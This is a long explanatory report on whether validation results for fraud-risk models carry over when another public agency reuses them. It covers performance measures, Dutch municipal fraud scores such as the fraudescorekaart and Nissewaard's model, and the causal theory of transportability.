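# Reusing a validated AI model in a different public agency: which guarantees survive, and how to revalidate

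## What it means to say that a model has been validated

Agencies that pay benefits, grants or loans receive more claims than their staff can check by hand. Many decide which claims to check using a risk model, a statistical formula or machine-learning system that uses the recorded facts about a claim to score how likely it is to be incorrect. Developers can test such a model on past claims that investigators have already found to be correct or incorrect, and people tend to call the model "validated" if it does well. The word causes few problems while the model stays where its developers tested it, but more when one agency (the receiving agency) takes over a model that another (the source agency) built or tested.

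The pressure to reuse models across agencies is growing, because people who defraud one programme often try others, and because a new programme has no past cases from which to build its own model. In August 2026 the US Department of Justice (2026) launched the National Fraud Detection Center, a prosecutor-led team combining analysts and "shared technology" from more than a dozen federal bodies. One founding member is the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, an oversight body that Congress created in 2020. It announced in *PRAC Joins National Fraud Detection Center to Strengthen Governmentwide Antifraud Efforts* (2026) that it would contribute its data and analytical capabilities.

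### How a model scores a claim

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims in a year and 2,000 of them are incorrect, so the base rate is 20 percent. The model gives each new claim a score between 0 and 1 based on its features, which are facts on file such as household size or reported income. Its developers fitted it to old claims, so features common among the incorrect ones raise the score. The agency chooses a threshold, flags every claim that scores above it, and sends the flagged claims to an investigator.

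Some flags will be wrong, and some incorrect claims will slip through. The confusion matrix counts all four outcomes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Correct claims | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| All claims | 2,400 | 7,600 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of incorrect claims that the model flags, here 1,600 of 2,000, or 80 percent. (Medical papers call it sensitivity.) The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that the model flags: 800 of 8,000, or 10 percent. Precision is the figure an investigator notices, the share of flagged claims that really are incorrect. It comes to 1,600 of 2,400, or 67 percent. So only one correct claim in ten gets a flag, yet one flag in three falls on a correct claim, because correct claims are four times as numerous. With base rate π, detection rate d and false positive rate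 f,

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f) = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08) = 0.67.

Because the base rate appears in that formula, precision depends on the agency's claims as well as on the model. An agency that investigates only flagged claims can calculate its precision but not its detection rate or false positive rate, which also require investigating a sample of the 7,600 claims that the model did not flag.

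All three figures change with the threshold. Lowering it catches more incorrect claims but also flags more correct ones. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, a guide to 32 measures, insist that the threshold should be based on the harm each type of error does, not on a statistical optimum. A threshold of 10 percent means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true case. In medicine, missing a case is typically the worse error. This is much less clear for benefits, where a false alarm may hold up the income of someone who did nothing wrong.

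Two other measures, ranking ability and calibration, do not need a threshold. Ranking ability is how often an incorrect claim scores higher than a correct one. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve, also called the c statistic), which is 0.5 for random ordering and 1 for perfect ordering. The example contains 2,000 × 8,000 = 16 million pairs of an incorrect and a correct claim, and an AUC of 0.90 would mean that the model orders 14.4 million of them correctly. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. About 30 percent of the claims that score around 0.3 should be incorrect, and the scores of all 10,000 claims should average 0.20, the share that are incorrect.

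A model can rank well and still be badly calibrated. Dividing every probability by 100, as Van Calster and colleagues suggest in the 2024 guide, does not change the AUC. In the example, no claim would then come near a sensible threshold, so the agency would investigate nobody.

### Five guarantees

"Validated" can refer to several quite different statements about a model's behaviour. In this report, a guarantee is one such statement together with the conditions under which it was tested.

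| Guarantee | What it would state in the example | What a test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | An incorrect claim outscores a correct one in 90 percent of pairs | Scores and true outcomes |
| Calibration | Of claims scored 0.3, 30 percent are incorrect | Scores and true outcomes, with enough claims at each level |
| Error rates at a threshold | The model flags 80 percent of incorrect and 10 percent of correct claims | The same, plus a fixed threshold |
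| Equality between groups | Correct claims from either of two groups face the same risk of a flag | The same, plus each claimant's group |
| Beneficial effect | The agency makes better decisions with the score than without it | A comparison with the agency's work without the score |

Success on one row is little evidence of success on the next. For example, the overall false positive rate of 10 percent means 800 false flags among 8,000 correct claims. If 6,000 of those claims come from one group of claimants and 2,000 from another, the false flags might split into 480 and 320. The rates would then be 8 percent and 16 percent, a twofold difference that can't be seen in the overall figure.

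Agencies care most about the guarantee of beneficial effect, and the other four guarantees together do not establish it. Van Calster and colleagues call it inappropriate to conclude from good ranking and calibration that a model can aid decisions. They propose a measure called net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives by their consequences, but it is still a calculation rather than an observed effect. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual sequence for a medical model, in which a separate impact study follows validation to find out whether using the model improves results. If experienced staff would have picked out the same 1,600 claims without the score, the score adds nothing, however high its AUC.

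### Internal, temporal and external validation

A test result depends partly on whose claims were used. Internal validation estimates performance in the population that supplied the development data, mainly to correct for overfitting, the tendency of a model to fit chance patterns in that data. In cross-validation, for example, developers divide the data into groups, build the model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each group has been left out once. Sperrin and colleagues cite a model for muscle injuries in footballers whose AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.59 after this kind of correction. Randomly splitting a dataset into one half for building and one for testing is also internal validation. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to the common practice of calling the two halves independent, since both come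 from the same source.

Temporal validation uses data from the same setting in a different period, such as the source agency's claims from the following year. External validation in the wider sense uses any data from outside the development set, and for a transfer the relevant data come from a different place. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) add the condition that testers apply the model as originally specified, without refitting it. If they refit it, they are testing a different model.

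### "Valid for" instead of "valid"

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that no number of external validations can establish that a model is ready for use elsewhere, because populations and measurements differ and both change over time.

When one study tested 104 cardiovascular disease models on new patients, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64. Adjusting for patient characteristics brought it back to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from the new patients being more alike, which makes them harder to rank. Differences in measurement can reduce performance more than differences in population. A system that predicted hip fractures from X-ray images had an AUC of 0.78. Its AUC dropped to 0.52, close to chance, when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on patient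 characteristics and on hospital factors such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. Much of the system's apparent accuracy had come from information about how the hospital handled the patient.

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, became less well calibrated over time. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk at the start of the period, in 2001, was 5.6 percent, against an observed death rate of 4.1 percent. By 2011 it predicted 7.6 percent, and the observed rate was 2.8 percent. Its AUC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Van Calster and colleagues report that, in general, calibration suffers more than ranking when the place or the period changes. A stable AUC is therefore not enough to show an agency that a model's predicted risks are still accurate.

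The evidence comes from medicine, but the definitions and arithmetic apply equally to claims, because in both fields a model uses recorded facts to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The size of the losses may differ between the two fields.

Sperrin and colleagues make the 2023 argument more usable by saying that a model is only ever "valid for" a particular population and setting. Targeted validation means choosing the intended use first and then finding test data that match it. Their example is T-MACS, a model for diagnosing heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain, which its developers built and tested in Manchester. A London hospital that wants to use the same model needs its own test, because its population and setting are different. A further study in Australia and New Zealand counts as external validation but offers little evidence for London. Where the development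 data are plentiful and already represent the intended population, a careful internal validation may be enough.

Sperrin and colleagues write that a model's performance varies between targets because case mix, baseline risk and the link between predictors and outcome differ. For agencies, these differences correspond to a different mix of claimants (covariate shift), a different rate of incorrect claims (label shift) and a different outcome from the same facts (concept shift). Where no local data exist and the model has been tested only elsewhere, a "validation gap" remains. Sperrin and colleagues recommend describing that gap and stating what would have to be true for the old results to hold.

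Riley and colleagues hold that each further successful test makes a model more likely to be useful in untested settings. That is reasonable if the results are similar, but when they vary widely, their average is little help in predicting how the model will perform at the next agency. One model for predicting deaths from COVID-19, tested in 24 patient groups from 16 countries, had a pooled AUC of 0.77, but the expected range in a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of observed to predicted deaths, the expected range was 0.23 to 1.89, which means the model could predict anywhere from little more than half the deaths that occurred to more than four times as many.

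### Four things that can move

"Reusing a model" covers at least four arrangements, and old test results bear differently on each.

A frozen model keeps the same weights and threshold when it moves to another agency. The source agency's results come from the same formula that the receiving agency will run, so the only doubt is whether the receiving agency's claims and surroundings resemble the source agency's.

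When the receiving agency retrains a method locally, it fits the same features and learning algorithm to its own past claims, which produces a new model. The old AUC was measured on the original model, so it shows at most that the method can work. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) treats tailoring a model to a new population and assessing it there as separate tasks, so an agency that has retrained the model still needs to assess it.

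It is harder to identify what was validated when a vendor product is configurable, because its customers may share little more than the brand name. MyChesCo's *SBA Deploys Palantir in Pandemic Loan Fraud Push* reports that the US Small Business Administration is using Palantir software to search its own loan data for anomalies and coordinated activity. Another agency that bought the same software would connect different data and might set different rules, so results from the loan programme would describe a configuration that the second agency does not have.

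The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's "Fraud Prevention Engine" mixes these arrangements. The committee trained this proof of concept on about 5 million applications for pandemic disaster loans and will adjust it for each programme, according to its executive director (Dieffenbach, 2026, *Statement of Kenneth R. Dieffenbach*). Part of the engine consists of fixed rules, such as a check for invalid Social Security numbers. These should work well in other programmes, since an invalid number is invalid everywhere. Another part looks for patterns that resemble known pandemic fraud. The committee wants to use the engine on programmes under a 2025 spending law. Most of that money goes to buying goods and services, and there is no obvious reason for procurement fraud to resemble fraud in loan applications.

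The published evidence for the engine is also weaker than it first appears. Federal News Network's *Pandemic watchdog builds fraud prevention AI engine* (2026) reported that the engine would have flagged at least tens of billions of dollars in fraudulent claims. In the written testimony, Dieffenbach referred instead to potentially tens of billions in payments flagged "for further scrutiny". Neither source gives the engine's precision, the share of flagged payments that are actually fraudulent, so the first claim can't be inferred from the second.

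The fourth arrangement is a general-purpose language model with local prompts, for example one that reads a case file and reports inconsistencies. The weights belong to a vendor and may be the same for every customer, but the source agency tested them in combination with the instructions and its own kind of documents. If the receiving agency rewrites the instructions to fit its own rules, or the vendor replaces the underlying model, the system is no longer the one that was tested. If the output is a written judgement without a probability, there is no calibration guarantee to carry over.

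### The portability trap

Local testing answers most of these doubts, but perhaps not all. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe a "portability trap", in which people fail to see that an algorithmic solution designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. They trace it to computer scientists' habit of valuing code that runs anywhere. Machine learning practitioners sort problems by type of task, so predicting reoffending, loan default and poor performance at work all become "binary classification", and the same tools appear to suit all three.

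The comparison comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that engineers developed in France for use in West Africa. The equipment failed there. Its designers had not considered how villages might share a generator, or how people metered and paid for electricity. They had assumed a way of using the equipment that did not carry over to the places where it was installed.

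For a risk model, this problem most affects the guarantee of equality between groups, because what ought to be equal depends on what follows from a flag. When a hiring screen wrongly passes a candidate, the employer holds an unnecessary interview, whereas a false positive in a criminal court can keep someone in jail. Similarly, the 800 false flags in the claims example could lead to 800 telephone calls in one agency and 800 suspended payments in another, with an identical confusion matrix. A receiving agency could measure every rate on its own claims, find them all acceptable, and still have adopted a standard of fairness that made sense only for telephone calls. Selbst and colleagues think that even two court districts may differ too much for a system to transfer well. They add that statistical methods for adapting a model to new data account only for changes in the distribution of features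 and outcomes, which leaves out most of what they mean by context.

The argument is conceptual and relies on cases like Akrich's, without data on how often fairness fails after a move. Its claim that a portable design will "almost always" undo fairness is therefore stronger than the evidence for it. Some evidence from practice does point the same way. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) cites research in which practitioners found it hard to adapt off-the-shelf fairness toolkits, such as AIF360 and Fairlearn, to their own models and uses.

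## Fraud scores that spread between agencies without any validation

Guarantees can survive a move between agencies only if the source agency had some. Dutch municipalities pay social assistance, the benefit of last resort, and each must check its own claimants. For about two decades, many of them relied on the same fraud score, although nobody had shown that it could distinguish incorrect claims from correct ones.

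### The scorecard

The *fraudescorekaart* ("fraud scorecard") was a spreadsheet with a programming script that UWV, the national employment agency, made available to municipalities more than twenty years ago. More than a hundred municipalities used it to score hundreds of thousands of people, according to *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, an investigation by Lighthouse Reports with the broadcaster VPRO and the newspaper NRC. The trade union federation FNV's *Fraudescorekaart meldpunt* puts the number at 158 municipalities from 2004 onwards.

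The indicators included occupation (such as taxi driver), level of education and living in a low-income neighbourhood. According to the IT news site Computable, hairdressers, builders and owners of small cleaning firms also quickly got a high score, and the system worked strongly against people living on caravan sites. The scorecard produced separate scores for six kinds of fraud, such as undeclared work, hidden savings and an undisclosed partner. The scores were points rather than probabilities, and people who later recalculated theirs reported figures as far apart as 54 and 5,610. Such scores can't be calibrated, but their ranking and their error rates at a threshold could still have been tested.

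A high score often led to extra checks, including unannounced home visits, and in some municipalities the difference in treatment was drastic. In 2022, FNV invited claimants to report their experiences, and 165 people responded. Of the 160 who answered a question about whether their score had led to extra checks, 90 believed it had. One of them, whose recalculated score for the risk of an undisclosed partner was 5,610, described officials searching wardrobes and a bathroom cabinet. The municipality later froze the benefit while it checked bank statements, and found nothing. The respondents chose to come forward and worked out their scores afterwards, so their accounts illustrate what a check could involve but can't show how often a high score caused one.

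Lighthouse Reports found that no scientific evidence supported the scorecard's variables or weights and that nobody had validated its calculations externally. Some inputs, such as "risk neighbourhood", depended on subjective interpretation. Lighthouse Reports also calls the scoring "random", but a lack of testing can't establish that. Some of the indicators may well have been associated with incorrect claims, but the municipalities had no way of knowing which ones or how strongly.

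### The same score under another name

The national phase-out in 2020 did not follow from a failed test either. In February of that year, a court banned SyRI, a government system that combined data to flag likely fraudsters, and the association of Dutch municipalities then warned its members to stop using the scorecard too. Lighthouse Reports obtained internal emails in which officials worried about appearances after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

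Some municipalities kept the same calculation inside a different product, DPS-Matrix. Four municipal social services had developed it in 2007, and twenty more were due to pilot it in early 2011, according to a government guide quoted in Stylo's *Links naar meer achtergrondinformatie over DPS Matrix*, a local blogger's dossier. DPS-Matrix combined a claimant's risk of breaking the rules with the chance of leaving benefits. A municipality could adapt the second calculation to local conditions and revise it over time, but the rules behind the fraud score were fixed, so no municipality could correct it from its own results. Each municipality decided how to respond to a high score, for example with a home visit. Labour councillors in Nieuwegein later wrote that municipalities had started tinkering with the system after 2012, against its designer's wishes. If so, the municipalities were no longer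 all using the same model.

One of the last users was Werk en Inkomen Lekstroom, the joint benefits office of Nieuwegein, Houten, IJsselstein and Lopik. Stylo's *Beleidsplan Handhaving 2022* (2022) quotes the office's enforcement plan. After an intake interview, an employee filled in a questionnaire. Applications that scored as low risk went through quickly, and the others got a full investigation. Between 2017 and 2021, 81 percent of applications scored as low risk and 19 percent as high risk. The office wrote that the method had proven its usefulness and that it used no algorithms. It gave no precision or detection rate to support the claim of usefulness, and the 81–19 split shows only how often the tool flagged someone.

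The office's four municipalities and Veenendaal stopped after the press coverage in June 2022. In 2023 the Dutch data protection authority gave five municipalities two months to explain why they had continued after 2020. Computable identified them as these five and reported that they would need a good explanation to avoid a fine. The four Lekstroom municipalities had already argued that the spreadsheet never decided who received a benefit and only helped determine who took the regular route and who took a shorter one.

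That defence has some merit, because most applicants did get a faster decision. But randomly selecting 19 percent of applicants for a full investigation would have spared the other 81 percent just as well, without singling out hairdressers. The score was worth having only if incorrect claims were more common among the people it flagged, and the office had no figures on this.

### Nissewaard: a tested model with unstable output

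Nissewaard, a municipality with about 2,300 people on social assistance, did have a test. It developed its model in 2017 and 2018 with Totta Data Lab, an Amsterdam company. Every quarter the company scored all current claimants, and the municipality investigated the ten with the highest scores.

Totta Data Lab's *Technische documentatie voorspelmodel bijstandsfraude* (2020) describes the model's data as records of current and former claimants in Nissewaard itself, covering benefits, children, holidays, missed obligations and past fraud investigations. The developers randomly assigned 75 percent of the data to training and 25 percent to testing. When they used a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, eight of the ten people with the highest scores in the test were proven cases. With RuleFit, a related method that gives readable reasons for each score, seven of the top ten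 were proven cases. The town adopted RuleFit in 2020.

This was internal validation, and ten people is a very small sample. With eight hits out of ten, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 44 to 97 percent. The test also differed from actual use, where the developers scored everyone as of the current date. In the test, they scored each proven case as it stood 62 days before the investigation began and everyone else as of a random date. Part of the apparent accuracy could therefore have come from how the dates were chosen.

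The documentation lists no data or model from any other municipality, though Totta Data Lab brought rules of thumb from earlier projects, such as needing about 3,000 clients and at least 50 proven cases for a model. Yet in De Ingenieur's *Algorithm predicts welfare fraud*, Jesse Luk, one of the company's founders, described an algorithm that various municipalities were using. Most likely, they shared a method and each got its own model. A government reply in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Raemakers en Verhoeven (beiden D66)* (2018) describes such an arrangement for a welfare-fraud algorithm initiated by Stimulansz, an organisation that supports municipalities. Four municipalities or partnerships had commissioned it, and each used only its own benefits records.

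The method also varied. De Ingenieur describes the algorithm as based on deep learning, but on Nissewaard's data neural networks did no better than picking people at random. Results in practice were also lower than in the later test. Luk said that two to five of the top ten turned out to be fraud. This suggests that another municipality should not have counted on seven or eight, although the figure may come from other towns and earlier versions and so does not measure a decline.

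Nissewaard defended the model by its results. In the town's privacy impact assessment, *DPIA Data analyse opsporing misbruik en fraude Participatiewet*, Buis, Schipper and Slavenburg (2020) reported that 40 checks a year had replaced more than 2,000, while the amount of detected irregularities rose from €60,000 to €75,000. Far fewer people had to hand over papers unnecessarily. The figures are also evidence that the model ranked cases better than chance in Nissewaard. If about 2,070 checks had found €60,000, 40 random checks should have found around €1,200. However, a few large cases could account for most of the €75,000, and irregularities may grow larger when most claimants no longer get a yearly check. The town also did not compare the model with 40 cases chosen by experienced staff.

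The model had also passed two reviews. Gemeente Nissewaard's *De FG over gebruik algoritmen* reports that the town's data protection officer concluded in August 2020 that the model met the requirements. The officer cited an ethics review by the Utrecht Data School, in which Nissewaard was the first of more than 30 organisations not to be advised to change anything. The officer's statement covers which data the town used and whether it could explain the process, but does not mention rerunning the model.

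Buis and colleagues had advised Nissewaard to consider an independent audit, and the town then commissioned the research institute TNO to investigate. According to the government's summary of the findings in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Kent (SP)* (2021), the program gave different outcomes for the same input, and it was difficult to check whether Totta Data Lab met the requirements for using the algorithm, including transparency. Nissewaard stopped using the program.

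The government's summary does not explain why the output varied. According to the technical documentation, splitting the data, choosing reference dates and building the decision trees all involve randomness. Repeating any of these steps can change the scores unless the developers fix the random numbers used, and the company retrained the model about once a quarter. Only ten of some 2,300 people make the list, so even small changes in the scores can decide who gets investigated.

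### "Many agencies use it, so it works"

Neither case gives a third agency much reason to trust the model, yet a long list of users can easily look like a reason. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Many agencies use the model.
2. An agency would notice if the model performed badly.
3. The agencies decided to use it independently of one another.
4. The model they use is the one that the next agency would receive.
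5. Their claimants and procedures resemble those of the next agency.

Even the number of agencies using fraud-prediction software can be hard to establish. In 2018 the Dutch government did not know how many of the country's 388 municipalities used it. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch councils use algorithms to identify potential social security fraudsters* (2018) named Lekstroom as a user of a model trained on known fraud cases, but four years later Lekstroom's benefits office wrote that it used no algorithms and had no plans to use them.

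Users may also fail to notice a bad model because a useless score can produce convincing results. Take the earlier example of 10,000 claims, 2,000 of them incorrect, and suppose that the score flags 19 percent of all claims at random. The flagged group then contains 1,900 claims, 380 of them incorrect. Flagged claims get a full investigation, and the others take the fast route. If a full investigation uncovers 90 percent of incorrect claims and the fast route only 10 percent, staff will find 342 incorrect claims among the flagged ones and 162 among the other 8,100. Those are rates of 18 percent and 2 percent, so flagged claims seem nine times as likely to be incorrect, although the score contains no information. An office could sincerely conclude that the score is useful. To find out whether it is, the office would have to investigate a random sample of low-scoring claims just as thoroughly.

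Independence matters because copied decisions add no evidence that a model works. Suppose agencies are twice as likely to adopt a model that works as one that doesn't. Ten independent adoptions would then multiply the odds that the model works by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But if agencies adopt a model because a national body offers it, they are equally likely to adopt it whether or not it works, so even 158 adoptions don't change the odds.

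The next agency would have received the same model if it adopted the scorecard, as long as nobody had altered it, but probably not if it adopted one of Totta Data Lab's models, which were trained on local records. Showing that claimants and procedures are similar requires evidence from the receiving agency, however many other agencies already use the product.

Municipalities may not have reasoned this way. When Buis and colleagues noted that many municipalities pursued risk-based enforcement, they were arguing that it was lawful, not that the model was accurate. The receiving agency can still use a long list of users to find out whom to ask for test results.

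### Two preconditions for any transfer

The two Dutch cases failed in different ways, and each suggests something to require before any question of transfer arises.

The scorecard lacked a documented test. Such a document should identify the model version, the claims and period used, how investigators established the true outcomes, and the threshold or list length. It should also give the results as counts, so that readers can see that "80 percent" meant eight people out of ten. When a vendor holds this information, the agency needs a contractual right to it. In *Algoritmes getoetst*, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) advises ministers to record agreements about an algorithm's use, particularly when they buy or outsource it, and to monitor continuously whether the other party keeps them. Dutch agencies can also use a guideline on the fairness of profiling algorithms, which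 the standards body NEN published in 2026 and TNO helped to develop (TNO, *Fair profiling with algorithms?*, 2026).

Nissewaard's model had a documented test, but its output was not reproducible. If the same file yields different scores on a second run, a hit rate of eight out of ten may apply only to the first run. A trained model, including a random forest, should give the same claim the same score every time. The vendor therefore needs to save the trained model along with the data and random settings that produced it, and to save and test the new version after each quarterly retraining. If some variation is unavoidable, the vendor can retrain the model twenty times on the same data and report how many of the top ten names stay the same.

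Scores can also vary when the formula is fixed, as it was in the scorecard. Two officials could disagree about whether a street belonged to a "risk neighbourhood" and so give the same person different scores. A receiving agency can check for both problems before signing a contract by having the vendor score one file twice and having two employees independently enter the same twenty applications.

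## When the claimants differ: transportability and covariate shift

A source agency's test results may be wrong for a receiving agency that serves different people, even if the test is well documented and the model always gives the same score for the same claim. For example, a model tested mostly on employees may have to score mostly self-employed claimants, whose incomes are harder to predict. The receiving agency can sometimes use its own case files to correct the source agency's figures for this difference before investigating any claims. The theory of transportability describes when such a correction is possible.

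Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complained in *External Validity* that the literature on generalising results mostly lists threats (reasons a finding might fail elsewhere) and rarely states the assumptions under which it would hold. They wrote that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They developed their theory for causal effects measured in experiments, so it is easiest to start with an effect and then turn to predictions.

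### The effect of an audit letter

Suppose the source agency ran a randomised trial of a letter warning claimants of a possible audit, and then checked every claim in the trial. The letter worked much better on younger claimants, and the receiving agency has fewer of them:

| Age group | Incorrect without letter | Incorrect with letter | Share of source claimants | Share of receiving claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
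| Under 35 | 30% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 35 and over | 15% | 13% | 40% | 80% |

In the source agency, the letter reduced the share of incorrect claims by 6.8 percentage points, from 24 to 17.2 percent. The receiving agency has never run a trial and wants to know how the letter would affect its own share of incorrect claims.

The analysis starts with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Here, one arrow runs from the letter to incorrect claims and another from age to incorrect claims. A third runs from age to the letter, because outside a trial an agency may send the letter to some age groups more than others.

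The analyst then adds a selection node, usually written S, wherever the two agencies might differ. Here a single node points at age. Leaving out an arrow from S to incorrect claims means assuming that people of the same age respond to the letter in the same way in both agencies.

For the separation test, the analyst deletes every arrow pointing into the letter, since chance alone determines who receives it in a trial, and checks whether holding the letter and age fixed blocks every path from S to incorrect claims. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path if the variable passes influence between its two neighbours on the path or is a common cause of both. A common effect of both neighbours already blocks the path, and holding it or one of its own effects fixed removes that block. The only remaining path here is S → age → incorrect claims, and holding age fixed blocks it. Pearl and Bareinboim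 call a set of variables that passes this test S-admissible.

If the test succeeds, the transport formula gives the answer:

P*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) P*(z), summed over all values of z.

In the example, x is the letter, y is an incorrect claim and z is the age group. do(x) means that the agency decides who gets the letter rather than just observing who got one. P refers to the source agency and P* to the receiving agency. The formula weights the source agency's trial result for each age group by that group's share at the receiving agency. With the letter, 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 13 = 14.4 percent of claims would be incorrect, and without it 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 15 = 18 percent. The effect is 3.6 points, so among 10,000 claims the letter would prevent 360 incorrect ones instead of 680.

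If the receiving agency has so far sent its letters to a different kind of claimant, S points at the letter. This difference doesn't affect the calculation, because the trial assigned letters at random. If the receiving agency had stricter rules about what claimants must report, a selection node would point directly at incorrect claims. That would rule out the transfer, because no recorded fact can block a path that consists of a single arrow. An analyst with no reason to think that the agencies share any mechanism would have to point a node at every variable, and could not then carry over any trial result.

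Larger diagrams may need several rounds of this reasoning. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) sets out a procedure that returns a correct formula whenever one exists. An agency may need less data if it only wants to know how much difference the letter makes. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) gives an example where estimating the difference requires fewer variables than estimating the full distribution of outcomes. A factor that raises the share of incorrect claims by the same number of points with and without the letter, for instance, cancels out of the difference.

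### When the recorded fact is only a stand-in

Reweighting by the wrong variable can make an estimate worse. Suppose that neither agency records age, but both record whether people apply online. In the source agency, 90 percent of claimants under 35 and 30 percent of older claimants apply online, which is 66 percent of all its claimants.

Suppose a receiving agency's claimants are the same ages as the source agency's, but 90 percent apply online because the agency has closed most of its counters. Applying online doesn't change how anyone responds to a letter, so the true effect is still 6.8 points. Reweighting by application channel would give 8.0, because it treats the additional online applicants as if they were young. If the receiving agency instead has the older claimants in the table, and they apply online at the same rate at each age as the source agency's claimants, the true effect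 is 3.6 points. Reweighting by channel then gives 5.6, which is closer than the unadjusted 6.8 but still far too high.

Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with an example from Los Angeles and New York, in which language skills stand in for age. They conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one, because two different diagrams can fit the same data and still require different formulas. The agency could not learn which diagram is right by collecting more data on channels and claims, but it could by recording age.

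A different formula applies if the letter itself changes the variable. Suppose the letter works partly by prompting people to call a helpline, and the receiving agency's helpline is hard to reach. The right weight is then the share of letter recipients who call in the receiving agency, P*(z|x), not the share of all claimants who call. The receiving agency can estimate this weight only if it already sends some letters and nothing else influences both who gets one and who calls.

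### From effects to predictions

A fraud model predicts the outcome of a claim without estimating what would happen if the agency changed anything. For such a model, the separation test becomes a simpler condition: once the features of a claim are known, it must make no difference to the outcome's probability which agency the claim came from. Covariate shift is the situation in which this condition holds but the mix of features differs. With X for the features and Y for the outcome,

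Under covariate shift, the distribution of claimant characteristics, P(X), differs between the two agencies, but claimants with the same characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes Y in both. Formally, P(Y | X = x, receiving) = P(Y | X = x, source) for every x that occurs in the receiving agency.

Nobody can check this equality without outcomes from the receiving agency. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, add a second condition, positivity (or overlap), which requires that every combination of features found in the receiving agency could also have occurred in the source agency. X may include features the model doesn't use. For example, if a score ignores employment type, the agencies can still include employment type when they compare their claimants.

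The word "transportability" has a narrower meaning in some medical writing. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) uses it only for a move to a population that does not overlap with the original one, and calls a move to a larger population that includes the original "generalisability". In those terms, extending one city's model to the whole country would be generalisability, and handing it to another city would be transportability.

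Predictions are more fragile than effects in that they depend on who usually receives the letter. If the source agency sends reminders to claimants with irregular incomes, fewer of their claims will be incorrect, and a model trained there will learn that lower risk. In an agency that sends no reminders, claims with the same features are more likely to be incorrect, so the equality above fails and no reweighting of features can repair it. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2025) shows how to predict outcomes under the new setting's policy instead. The method requires data on who received the intervention and on everything that influenced both whether they received it and the outcome.

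### Calibration can survive while ranking changes

Covariate shift preserves one kind of calibration. Van Amsterdam proved in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) that a model whose predicted probability is right for every combination of features stays perfectly calibrated in the new population. The model's error for a given combination is the gap between its prediction and the true probability, and covariate shift changes neither. If the gap is zero for every combination in the source agency, and no new combinations appear in the receiving agency, the average gap there is also zero, whatever the mix of claims.

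Ordinary calibration tests don't check for this because they group claims by score, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that among claims scored 0.30, 25 percent of tenants' claims and 45 percent of homeowners' claims are incorrect. If the source agency has three tenants for every homeowner at that score, 30 percent of the claims are incorrect and the model passes the test. If the receiving agency has three homeowners for every tenant, 40 percent are incorrect, so the model understates the risk even though the share of incorrect claims within each group is the same. Van Amsterdam defines perfect calibration in the weaker way, score by score, but the theorem assumes the stronger kind. The theorem therefore doesn't fully support the paper's summary that calibration "remains stable".

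Multicalibration is a compromise between the two. It requires predictions to be right on average within each of many overlapping groups, such as tenants, homeowners and tenants under 35. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) shows that a multicalibrated model can keep its average error small in a population its developers did not know in advance, if the groups are rich enough to describe how that population differs from the original one. In the example, calibrating the model separately for tenants and homeowners would be enough.

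A model's ability to rank claims can change even when every probability it gives is exactly right. Suppose each claim has either a 10 or 60 percent risk of being incorrect, and the model always gives the true figure. With equal numbers of both kinds, the AUC is 0.77. If 90 percent of claims are high-risk, it falls to 0.59, because most claims, correct or incorrect, now have the same score. A move in the opposite direction would raise the AUC by the same amount. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (2021) suggests reading the AUC of such models as a measure of how widely risks are spread in the population. The AUC can therefore fall after a move without the model having got worse, though the receiving agency still has a less useful ranking.

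Van Amsterdam looked for this pattern in published tests of heart disease models. The change in AUC between the original study and later ones varied about eight times as much for models that forecast future illness as for models that diagnose a present one. This fits the theory, since forecasts typically use causes of the outcome, such as age and cholesterol, and the mix of those causes changes in a new population. Diagnoses typically use symptoms, for which a change in the base rate is the more natural assumption. But the evidence is thin, because only 16 of the 1,170 tests were of diagnostic models and the data did not include calibration. Fraud models probably use both types of feature, such as an irregular income, which may cause a mistake in a claim, and a mismatch with bank records, which results from one.

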